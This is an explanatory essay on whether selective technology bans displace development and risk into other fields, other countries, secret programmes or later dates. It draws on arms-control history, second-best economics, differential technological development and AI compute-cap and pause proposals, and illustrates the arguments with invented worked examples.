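# Whether banning some technologies shifts development and risk to others

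## What a selective ban is and how it can move risk

A selective ban prohibits or caps some technologies, techniques or inputs but leaves close alternatives unrestricted. For example, if a treaty limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system but doesn't restrict research into better training methods, developers can shift money and staff into that research and get a more capable system from the permitted computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty with such a limit and also restricts research, because better algorithms could otherwise continue to make AI more capable.

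When a government, a treaty or a group of companies bans one line of work, the money, talent and rivalry behind it may go away, or they may move to something the ban does not cover. This problem, called displacement, arises with both weapons treaties and limits on civilian science.

### What a ban can prohibit

The widest bans cover a whole field of technology. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits producing or using any biological weapon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Arms Control?* describes it as the first international treaty to ban producing an entire type of weapon.

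A selective ban prohibits one technique but allows other work in the field to continue. The essay *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* discusses barring "neuralese", a style of AI reasoning that runs in internal numbers instead of readable text. Such a ban is meant to shift developers to systems whose reasoning people can monitor, though they would use more computing power to reach the same capability.

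Other bans restrict an input that developers need to build the technology. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval for runs above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

A limit on quantity keeps an activity legal but caps how much of it anyone may do. Cold War treaties, for example, capped numbers of missiles. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of an AI company cutting the share of its computing power spent on making models more capable from 66% to 20%.

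Finally, use-based regulation restricts how people may use a technology but not its development. One example is China's rule against AI-generated content without a clear label, which Packin and Jabotinsky cite in *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us*.

Bans with the same aim can take several of these forms, and each form leaves a different gap. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) covers caps on computing power, a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips and bans on named lines of algorithmic research, all as ways to stop the same development.

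Most bans are also less complete than the word "ban" suggests. Iglesias Keller and Appelman (2026) observe in *An anatomy of digital technology bans* that these measures "rarely amount to complete prohibitions". Their study is a conceptual analysis of how governments justify bans and doesn't count them, but individual cases fit this observation. Italy lifted its ban on ChatGPT after a few weeks. In August 2022 the US Treasury blacklisted Tornado Cash, software that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. Packin and Jabotinsky cite a report that it processed over $2 million the next day, which was possible because the code runs without anyone operating it.

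### Three directions of breadth

A ban can be broad or narrow across fields, within a field and across countries. It is broad across fields if it covers other technologies that lead to the same danger, broad within a field if it covers every technique, and broad across countries if it binds everyone who could do the work.

A ban that looks comprehensive in one respect is often selective in another. The Ottawa Treaty prohibits the production and use of all antipersonnel land mines and calls for the elimination of existing ones. But it covers no other weapon, and the Council on Foreign Relations lists the United States, China and Russia among the countries that are not party to it. A fully comprehensive ban would block every way of obtaining the same dangerous capability in every country that could obtain it.

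How much of a field a ban covers depends heavily on its wording, because companies can relabel their work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition of restricted AI research that still holds when companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to avoid it. They point out that the simplest such definition would cover everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one so that companies can still use their computing power for safety work, and they accept that it will restrict some harmless research. An even narrower definition would spare more of that research but leave more room for development to shift into work the ban doesn't cover.

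### Four channels of displacement

A selective ban can move risk to a neighbouring technique. Companies train large language models in two stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for the rival company Anthropic that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures, as reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), show how much capability can vary at a similar loss. Two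 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have about the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Both Pachocki and Kaplan work for companies that such a limit would bind.

Limits on computing power have a similar gap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined which past algorithmic improvements researchers could still have developed under various caps, and concluded that caps alone would be unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If those rates continued, a system that today needs 100 times the permitted computing power would fit under the cap after about four years at the slow rate or about 14 months at the fast one, so nobody can say with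 confidence how long a fixed cap would hold. Buyers can also substitute hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes earlier work predicting that developers cut off from advanced chips will look for ways to use larger numbers of weaker ones.

A ban in one country can shift development to another when researchers, investment or orders cross the border, or when a rival speeds up because it sees an opening. A rival that carries on as before has not taken up any displaced effort, but it may still catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause on anyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. However, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US limit would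 also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

A ban may shift development of the same technology to secret or less careful actors. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) warns that a pause could drive AI work underground, or towards "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". An exemption for national security could move it from civilian companies into the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. However, few people can advance the most capable AI systems, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

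A selective ban can move risk to a later date. It may hold back one part of a technology while the other parts improve. The unused capability that builds up, called an overhang, can be released quickly when the limit ends or someone breaks it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines a proposed deal between the United States and China that would pause AI software from about 2030 while the stock of computing power grew roughly 100-fold by 2033. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase in computing power would make a later burst of AI-driven research about five times faster. A 100-fold increase would make it about 25 times faster, so research that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. Forethought leans towards pausing hardware first and letting software advance slowly, which would leave a smaller overhang.

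An overhang can also shrink the lead of whoever is ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that everyone obeys. A follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years of it. The philosopher Toby Ord, as reported in *toby ord on where agi timelines go wrong*, worries that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race once the moratorium ends.

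There is little historical evidence for this channel. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for an externally imposed pause followed by rapid catching up, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled around the Second World War and jumped in the 1960s once private buyers could get jet engines. AI Impacts suggests some reasons: governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and researchers leave a banned field, and suppliers improve an input more slowly when they lose a major customer. But if governments seldom lift a ban completely, there are few cases that show what happens when one ends outright, which weakens the evidence against overhang. Overhang seems to be a danger mainly when a limit stops one input, lets the others grow and then ends suddenly.

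### Uneven risk and the net change

Risk is uneven when danger falls in the restricted area but rises, or goes unwatched, in others. This can happen without any displacement. Inspectors and the public may focus on the banned field while an older danger in a neighboring field grows for reasons unrelated to the ban. Uneven risk does not necessarily mean that total risk has risen, which depends on whether the increase in other areas exceeds the decrease in the restricted one.

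The following sum is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A ban stops an amount of effort E in field A, where each unit does harm a. A share d of that effort, the displaced share, reappears in field B, where each unit does harm b. The ban removes harm of Ea and adds harm of Edb, so:

Net change in harm = E(db − a)

A negative result means less harm overall. The ban backfires when d is greater than a/b.

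Suppose a ban stops 100 units of effort on a technology that causes 2 units of harm per unit of effort, and some of that effort moves to a substitute that causes 3. If 40% of the effort moves, the ban removes 200 units of harm and adds 120, a net change of −80. Risk is then uneven, but there is less of it. If 90% moves, the ban adds 270 units, and the net change is +70. The ban breaks even when two thirds of the effort moves.

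If the substitute had been no more dangerous than the banned work, a/b would have been at least 1, and the ban could have backfired only by prompting more effort than it stopped. That can happen. Bostrom notes that a push for a pause may draw attention to a technology's strategic importance and intensify the competition over it.

If people obey the ban for only a fraction of the effort it covers, the net change in risk shrinks by the same fraction.

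| Ban | Displaced share | Compliance | Net change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 0.4 | 100% | −80 |
| Partial | 0.9 | 100% | +70 |
| Partial | 0.4 | 90% | −72 |
| No displacement | 0 | 30% | −60 |

With these numbers, a ban that displaces some activity but that nearly everyone obeys reduces harm more than a ban that displaces none but that most people ignore. The second ban would need compliance above 36% to reduce harm more than the first. But a widely obeyed ban can still increase harm. If the displaced share is 0.9 and compliance is 90%, harm is 63 units higher than it would be without the ban.

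The sum is valid only if harm is proportional to effort, which is doubtful for technologies where a single success could be catastrophic. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a powerful AI system in the world, which accumulates every month, from the danger of building a stronger one, which depends on how far developers advance. A pause removes only the second danger, and only while it lasts. A company also resumes with more computing power than it had before the pause, and if danger rises faster than the speed of development, catching up adds further risk.

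The sum also assumes that the ban makes nobody more careless or secretive. Suppose the 70 units of effort that violate the watertight ban are carried out in secret, and the harm from each rises from 2 to 2.5. The net change is then −25 instead of −60. The same increase in harm for the 10 units that violate the partial ban changes its result only from −72 to −67.

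## The case that selective bans push danger elsewhere

Critics of selective bans argue that they leave the motives behind the banned work in place. Two states that fear each other will still do so after they agree to build fewer missiles. They keep their engineers and defence budgets, and each expects the other to look for an advantage in whatever the agreement leaves out. On this view, a selective ban leads the rivals to build something else, which may be more dangerous.

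### Bull's warning

In 1971 Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, studied the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a precedent for the American and Soviet talks on nuclear arms. He found that the treaty of 1922 "channelled competition into the field of cruisers, destroyers, and submarines" (quoted in Gray, 1974, *The Urge to Compete*). According to the historian Ernest May's foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), Bull concluded that limits on big-gun warships had stimulated work on alternatives such as aircraft carriers, and that something similar could happen if Washington and Moscow dealt only with intercontinental nuclear weapons.

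Bull did not oppose arms control, and he thought limited agreements were more realistic than general disarmament. But he also held that political tensions cause wars more than weapons do, and a limit on one class of weapon can leave those tensions in place. The analyst Bruce Berkowitz, whose argument John Maurer summarises in the same volume, compares arms limits to price controls, which hold down prices but don't remove the causes of inflation.

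### How a cap on weapons can pay for research

In 1981 the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator formally described how this shift could happen inside a government. They argued that treaties like SALT I, the American and Soviet agreements of 1972, would generally speed up the race to improve weapons, and might raise military spending and reduce security. Most people expected such treaties to lower spending and make both countries safer.

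In their model, a defence bureau chooses between buying existing weapons and researching new ones. A treaty caps the existing weapons but not research, so the bureau shifts money it would have spent on those weapons into research. If the research succeeds, the bureau can buy a new weapon that the treaty doesn't cover. Two theorems identify the conditions under which a treaty leads to new weapons technology and to higher spending.

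A simplified version of the bureau's choice, with invented numbers, illustrates such conditions. Suppose a bureau has $100 billion a year and spends $70 billion on weapons and $30 billion on research. A treaty then limits its weapons purchases to $40 billion, which frees $30 billion. The outcome depends on how much of that money the legislature takes back.

| Budget after the treaty | Weapons | Research | Share of freed money that moves to research |
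|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion | 100% |
| $80 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion | 33% |
| $70 billion | $40 billion | $30 billion | 0% |
| $60 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion | None, and research falls |

Research grows only if the legislature cuts the bureau's budget by less than the treaty saves. If the budget stays fixed, the whole saving moves to research, and the displaced share is 1. The most important assumption is therefore that the bureau keeps its budget.

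A bureau with a fixed budget can't spend beyond it, so total spending rises only if the legislature pays for what the research produces. Suppose that after some years of doubled research the bureau has a new weapon that costs $45 billion a year to buy, and research then returns to $30 billion. If the legislature agrees to fund the weapon, the budget is $115 billion, more than before the treaty.

A legislature might instead set the budget afresh each year and weigh every dollar against schools or lower taxes. The freed money then has no claim to stay in defence, and research grows only if having fewer weapons makes research more valuable. Let S be the amount by which a one-dollar cut in weapons raises the value of an extra dollar of research. Let D be the amount by which each added dollar of research lowers the value of the next one. After a small cut in weapons, the government adds research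 until the last dollar is again worth no more than it would be elsewhere:

Extra research per dollar cut from weapons = S/D

If each dollar that a treaty cuts from weapons purchases adds 50 cents of research, total spending falls. If it adds more than a dollar, total spending rises, even though nobody protected the budget. Research grows when it can make up for missing weapons, for example when a state with fewer missiles wants each one to be more accurate. But research can also stay flat or fall, because a better guidance system is worth less to a state that is allowed to fit it to only a few missiles.

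A treaty therefore pushes money into research if the bureau can keep its budget or if research is a good substitute for the capped weapons. There are reasons to expect both in an arms race. According to Gray, American military agencies used the Soviet threat to justify themselves, while their real contest was with the other services and the budget office. A service in that position would fight to keep its money after losing a weapon. Scoville (1977) wrote that money saved on missile defences under the 1972 agreements often went to offensive weapons, and that winning support for arms control required approving new programmes.

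Negotiators find it easier to limit the number of weapons than their quality. Gelber notes in *Technical Innovation and Arms Control* that SALT I set rough numerical ceilings on deployment, and that the wording of limits on quality became a major difficulty in the next round of talks. Meanwhile, both sides were under pressure to improve their weapons. A treaty that also barred them from deploying improved versions would make research less attractive, because they could not use the results.

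The assumption about budgets is weaker outside Washington. Gray doubts that bureaucracies in different capitals behave alike, especially under political leaders who exert more control, and suspects that writers on the subject have exaggerated how freely officials can pursue their own goals. If the Soviet leadership could move the savings to another ministry, the model would apply only to the American side of the arms race.

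Investors in private companies who expected to profit from banned work can take their money out of the field altogether, which a defence bureau can't do with its appropriation. But some of a company's resources are hard to withdraw. An AI company that has already bought its chips will want to use them, so if a limit rules out one training method, the company has good reason to turn to another. Kaplan warned of this kind of shift, to reinforcement learning.

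### The theory of the second best

Economists have a more general reason to distrust partial fixes. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition for an ideal outcome in an economy can't be met, the best outcome still available usually requires departing from the other conditions as well. An encyclopedia entry, *Theory of Second Best*, gives an example of an unmet condition, in which a firm with monopoly power sets its price above the cost of making one more unit.

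Suppose a monopolist owns a polluting factory and keeps output low to keep the price high. This hurts customers but reduces the smoke that neighbours breathe. If the government breaks up the monopoly and output rises, customers might gain $10 million while the neighbours lose $15 million. Correcting one fault would then leave people worse off overall, because the monopoly had been limiting pollution. If a proper pollution tax had already been in place, the same reform would have been an improvement.

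A selective ban can increase total harm. Suppose two dangerous technologies both attract too much effort because their developers bear only part of the risk, and the first draws money and talent that would otherwise go to the second. Banning the first shifts those resources to the second, and total harm rises if the second is dangerous enough.

Lipsey and Lancaster were writing about economic efficiency, so their theorem applies to technology bans only by analogy. It shows that correcting one distortion may not improve matters, which is not enough to establish that selective bans make things worse. According to *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, showing that a change in one market will help requires specific knowledge of that market and its relations to others. For a ban, the equivalent is knowing how much effort will move to a substitute and how harmful that substitute is. The same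 doubt applies to repealing a selective ban or adding a second one, since those are partial changes too.

*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* is harsher, treating the theory as perhaps useful for "blackboard demonstrations" but incapable of advancing the analysis of public issues. That seems right for predicting what a particular ban will do. But the theorem still rules out the common inference that banning a dangerous technology must have reduced danger.

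### Displaced harm in AI regulation

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes a related criticism of risk-based AI regulation, which sorts AI systems into categories such as high-risk and low-risk and sets stricter rules for the more dangerous ones. In Paz's view, this approach treats risk as a fixed property of a system, when it depends on how developers, customers and institutions respond to the rules.

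A developer can respond to stricter rules without becoming safer. It can move a function to another organisation or country, pass the risk to customers, or replace a regulated practice with "adjacent, less visible alternatives". It might also split a high-risk system into modules, or rebrand it, so that it no longer counts as high-risk. Harm then shifts from the area the regulator measures to one it doesn't, and a regulator who looked only at the first area would conclude that the rule had worked.

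Some of these movements were described above, such as a shift to more secretive actors, but Paz adds that risk can also move from technical failures to organisational ones. For example, a hospital could buy a diagnostic system that passes every required test, and then cut the staff who used to catch its mistakes. Patients may be no safer, even though the technology is the same and nobody has evaded the rule.

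Paz supports this by arguing that people in complex systems adapt to each intervention and that small changes can have large effects. In arguing that harm moves, Paz gives no example of a rule that moved it and no estimate of how much. The reasoning makes displacement plausible but doesn't show how common it is. Paz calls displacement "a predictable failure mode", but also holds that the effects of rules in such systems are often unpredictable. If so, a rule might sometimes displace very little harm, or even make neighbouring areas safer.

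The claim is also hard to test, because the harm is supposed to reappear where monitoring is weak. A lack of recorded harm there could mean that none has moved or that nobody has noticed it. To find out which, researchers would have to measure harm in the neighbouring areas before and after the rule took effect.

Most of the rules Paz discusses cover particular uses of a technology and leave the technology itself legal. If the argument is sound, it counts against use-based regulation at least as much as against bans on development. Paz doesn't recommend giving up on either, but proposes that governments simulate how people will adapt to a rule before adopting it, then watch the results and revise the rule.

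### Whether moved effort means more danger

None of these arguments shows that risk rises when some effort moves elsewhere. By the sum given earlier, that also depends on how harmful the substitute is. Maurer, in Goldstein and Maurer, accepts that the view that the 1922 treaty redirected naval rivalry has considerable merit, but judges the cruiser competition that followed to have been much less expensive and provocative than the battleship race the treaty prevented.

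People tend to start with the option that serves them best, so a ban leaves them with a second choice that costs more or works less well. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1987) cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington's observation that arms races tend to focus on the forces with which each side is "best able to harm" the other. A ban on those forces would push both sides towards less effective weapons, but these can still be more dangerous to everyone else, for instance because they are harder to control.

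Huntington also argued, in 1958, that races to build more weapons are more likely to end in war than races to build better ones. Building more weapons requires ever greater sacrifices from the population, whereas building better ones mostly redirects what a country already spends. If Huntington was right, the shift from buying weapons to research that Brito and Intriligator predicted could make war less likely. They saw it as a threat because the new weapons might be destabilising. The effect depends on what the research produces, which a model of budgets can't predict.

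Critics of selective bans can argue that people usually understand the banned technology better than its replacement. Governments tend to ban a technology after it has caused harm or alarmed experts, and by then inspectors have some idea of what to look for. The replacement may have no inspectors and no agreed safety tests, so switching to it could increase risk even if the two technologies are equally dangerous in themselves.

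Suppose a familiar technology and its new substitute would each cause 4 units of harm per unit of effort without oversight. Oversight prevents three quarters of the harm from the familiar technology but only one quarter from the substitute, leaving 1 unit of harm from the first and 3 from the second. Banning the familiar technology would then increase total harm if more than a third of the effort moved to the substitute. If regulators oversaw the substitute equally well, its harm would also fall to 1 unit, and even a complete shift would leave total harm unchanged.

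An unfamiliar technology isn't necessarily dangerous, and some substitutes will be harmless. The argument that bans push danger elsewhere is stronger when developers choose a substitute because it is hard to detect. A company that wants to escape a rule will look for work that inspectors can't recognise, while one that only has money to spare may choose work that is easy to see. The defence bureau's move to research hides some of its work even if nobody wants to evade the treaty, because a satellite can photograph missile silos but not the results of a laboratory experiment.

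## The case that selective bans steer development somewhere safer

Supporters of selective bans often want development to shift to safer alternatives. A government that restricts coal power hopes investors will put their money into solar and wind farms. The proposal to bar neuralese, AI reasoning that people can't read, is similarly meant to steer developers toward reasoning that people can read.

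By the sum given earlier, displacement alone can't make a ban backfire if the substitute is no more dangerous than the banned work. If the effort moves to work that protects people, more displacement improves the result. Suppose a ban stops 100 units of effort that each do 2 units of harm, and each unit that moves prevents 1 unit of harm. Total harm falls by 240 units if 40% of the effort moves and by 290 if 90% does.

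### Choosing which technology comes first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Bostrom thought a ban probably can't prevent a technology that is profitable and doesn't need rare materials or large factories. But governments can affect when it arrives and which other technologies exist by then.

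Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Suppose scientists would learn to make a dangerous pathogen in 10 years and a vaccine against it in 12. A leaky ban might delay the pathogen by only one year. But if some of the displaced biologists work on the vaccine and finish it a year early, it will be ready when the pathogen arrives.

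An imperfect ban is of little use if one violation would be catastrophic and no defence is ready. Bostrom thought imperfect rules might be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) finds Bostrom too dismissive of imperfect bans. He compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

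*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into advice for governments and research funders. It distinguishes risk-increasing technologies from safety, defensive and substitute technologies, which reduce risk. The examples below come from a chapter by Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors, in *Differential Technology Development*.

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example |
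|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates a danger or makes one worse | Research that makes a pathogen spread more easily |
| Safety | Changes a risky technology so that it does less damage | Equipment that captures carbon at a fossil fuel power plant |
| Defensive | Protects people without changing the risky technology | A vaccine against a whole class of pathogens |
| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels |

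A selective ban pushes effort mainly towards substitutes, because people still want what the banned technology gave them. Safety and defensive technologies usually need separate funding.

Scientists have proposed vaccinating wild animals with a modified virus that passes from one animal to the next. This would be cheap, but releasing a virus designed to spread is risky. Sandberg suggests that vaccines delivered without a virus could protect the animals more safely. Banning only the spreading kind would give researchers a reason to develop the safer kind, since the disease would still need a remedy.

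A substitute doesn't have to be competitive when a ban begins. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, a panel that costs $100 would cost about $11 after ten doublings. A restriction on fossil fuels that sends more orders to solar manufacturers therefore helps make solar power cheaper, which attracts more buyers. But a dangerous substitute could get cheaper in the same way.

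Slowing a dangerous technology also gives engineers time to build safety features into it. Sandberg warns that features added late often don't work. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks, but the military resented them and may have set the codes to all zeros.

### How many people have to cooperate

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorts strategies by how many people must cooperate. A single well-funded group can carry out a local strategy. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as countries or voters, to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group refuses.

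Yudkowsky classifies speeding up a desirable technology as a local strategy and slowing down a dangerous one as a majoritarian strategy. Halting a technology, as the computer scientist Bill Joy urged in 2000, tends to require unanimity, which Yudkowsky considers impossible. He therefore recommends asking how much anyone can realistically speed up or slow down each technology, and which ones should come first. He points out that raising $100 million is difficult, but much easier than changing politics across the world.

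Sandberg argues in general terms that a large number of independent actors makes a halt harder to maintain but protective work easier to start. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 laboratories could each build a dangerous device, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one builds it is 64%. If 20 funders each have an independent 5% chance of paying for a neglected vaccine, the chance that at least one does so is also 64%.

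A selective ban combined with funding for protective work needs less cooperation than a halt, because most developers need to obey the ban only long enough for one funder to develop a defence. But Yudkowsky adds that a strategy relying on most developers to cooperate works only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. He thinks AI may not meet that condition, because the first system to improve itself beyond human intelligence could determine what happens to everyone. If so, the companies that ignored a ban would decide the outcome even if most companies obeyed it.

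Governments could also slow several dangerous technologies together, so that delaying one wouldn't leave people exposed to another. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers this for AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and accepts that coordination may be hard. But it argues that delaying AI alone by a year might still reduce total risk, because AI is probably the most dangerous of the three. On this argument, governments that can't agree to restrict all three should start with the most dangerous one.

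### Narrow agreements as first steps

A narrow agreement can be worth more than the harm it prevents directly. In *Mechanics of some limited disarmament measures* (RAND Corporation, 1961), Allen Ferguson analysed how disarmament affects the economics of military power. He found that an agreement generally does more if it covers a broader range of weapons. But a narrow agreement gains value if it makes the next one easier to reach.

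Suppose a broad treaty would prevent 100 units of harm but negotiators have a 20% chance of securing it, so its expected benefit is 20 units. A narrow treaty would prevent 10 units and has a 90% chance of success, so its expected benefit is 9. But if signing the narrow treaty has a 30% chance of leading to the broad one, its expected benefit rises to about 33. With these numbers, negotiators should start with the narrow treaty if that chance is above about 14%.

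Ferguson also found that narrow measures may reinforce one another by making secret work disproportionately difficult. For example, suppose a state building illegal missiles has a 50% chance of hiding each of three things: its factory, its fuel supply and its test flights. If a treaty bans only the factory, the state has a 50% chance of escaping notice. If further treaties ban the fuel supply and test flights, and inspectors look for each of the three independently, that chance falls to 12.5%.

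According to Ferguson, banning even an inefficient weapon that nobody uses can have some effect. One likely reason is that such a weapon may become the best one left after a treaty bans the others.

Ferguson's results depend on restrictive assumptions. A first agreement can also make the next one harder, because politicians may lose interest once they have signed something. Scoville observed that arms control needed new weapons programmes to win support, and each new programme creates jobs and contracts that people will defend in the next round of talks.

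### Limits on particular sectors

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman modelled how an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. If the new one leads to a disaster, it does damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

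Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it seem less likely. With the values that Acemoglu and Lensman use as an example, the estimated chance starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. A sector should adopt the new technology when:

Extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × what the sector would then lose

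Sectors where the technology would do the least damage should therefore adopt it first, and the others should wait until a disaster looks less likely. In the example, the best schedule takes about 40 years to reach every sector. It takes almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong.

Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Suppose the technology could do 5 units of damage on social media, with the platforms bearing 1, and 3 units in factories, with the owners bearing 2. Factories should adopt it first because the total damage there is smaller, but the platforms will adopt it sooner because they have less to lose. A tax at the same rate on every sector would delay both without reversing their order.

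A separate tax for each sector could correct the order by charging companies for the damage they don't bear, but a government would need detailed knowledge of every sector to set the right rates. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule that temporarily bars the technology from the sectors where it could do the most damage and lets the others choose whether to use it. They prove that some version of this rule improves on having no regulation if companies in every sector bear less than the full damage and the sectors are otherwise alike. Combining the rule with a uniform tax generally works better than using either alone.

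This is a good argument for restricting the most dangerous sectors first. However, the model leaves out displacement. Each sector decides separately, so barring one from using the technology moves no money or staff to another. If money and staff did move, they would go to sectors where the technology does less damage, though those sectors might then adopt it too soon. The model's bans also restrict only who may use the technology, which keeps improving regardless. The model therefore supports limits on dangerous uses more directly than it supports bans on research.

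### Growth after one industry stalls

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses the example of nuclear power to answer opponents of stopping a major technology, who sometimes warn that society would decline without it or that only a police state could enforce the ban. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to produce 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Regulation then made new plants so expensive that no plant begun after 1978 was finished until 2023, and nuclear power's share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts thinks this probably slowed economic growth, but other industries kept growing and innovating.

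Research on nuclear power didn't simply move abroad either. According to AI Impacts, countries that build new plants still use designs from before 1970. AI Impacts argues that innovation in most industries depends on a few cities with skilled workers, investors and reliable laws, which other countries can't easily recreate. The AI Futures Project similarly assumes that followers need a leader when it argues that a US limit would also slow Chinese companies.

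The nuclear case is good evidence that an economy can do without one promising technology, but weaker evidence that effort moved somewhere safer. Total economic growth doesn't show where the engineers and investors went, and utilities still had to generate electricity some other way. AI Impacts also accepts that AI differs from earlier technologies in relevant ways, since people can do the research remotely and easily copy a finished system.

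### Predicting which technology is dangerous

A government can steer development only if it knows which technologies are dangerous, and even experts get this wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that military censors saw no use for the work and let Ufimtsev publish it, and that American engineers then translated it and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

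Bostrom's own examples also look dated. In 2002 he listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies that seemed especially worth promoting. He acknowledged its dangers but thought it would help people build defences against nanotechnology. He also recommended surveillance because it would make rules easier to enforce. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. A government that had followed the 2002 list would have sped up a technology that many people who worry about catastrophic risks now want to slow down.

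A defence can itself create danger. A shield against nuclear missiles protects the country that has it, but Nielsen notes that it could also make that country more willing to attack, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that even before any defence is built, a leading military power might strike first if it expected its rivals to acquire defences soon.

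The same research often serves both protective and harmful work. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in critical infrastructure, where operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years because the systems can't stop running. Banning the research would take the tool away from defenders too, but allowing it would help attackers more than defenders. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about nanotechnology. He thinks a defence usually requires more sophisticated technology than the attack it must stop, as with bulletproof vests, which came centuries after guns.

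*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) is more optimistic because large organisations can afford new technologies before small groups can. If small groups are always ten years behind, faster science gives large organisations a bigger technological lead. They can use that lead for defence, as governments and companies did when they deployed mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. On this view, slowing research that both sides use could weaken defenders more than attackers. But the argument assumes that the attackers are small groups, so it offers little reassurance about rival states with similar budgets.

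A government that relied on steering alone would also need defences that work in every field where a single attack could be catastrophic. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expresses doubt that defences can block all weapons of mass destruction, though it says faster work on defences might avoid some risks.

Sandberg accepts that people often misjudge new technologies but thinks prediction is easier in some cases, such as when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Before anyone built nuclear weapons, physicists could tell they would be more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. A selective ban should steer effort toward safer technology most reliably when the substitute lacks the dangerous feature. For example, a vaccine that can't spread between animals lacks the feature that makes self-spreading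 vaccines risky. But switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning doesn't remove the danger if it comes from how capable the finished AI system is.

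## The cases for comprehensive bans and for regulating uses instead

One way to prevent displacement is to ban every route to a dangerous capability, so that developers cannot switch to an alternative route. Another is to ban no field, so that no development is displaced, and instead restrict harmful uses and prepare society to withstand them.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

In 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that people should give up the most dangerous lines of work in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics. He singled out these fields because their products might copy themselves, so an engineered germ or a microscopic machine could keep spreading after the person who released it lost control of it.

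Joy also expected these technologies to be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Governments built nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the newer technologies for profit. Someday a person might need only knowledge to cause mass destruction, without uranium or a large factory.

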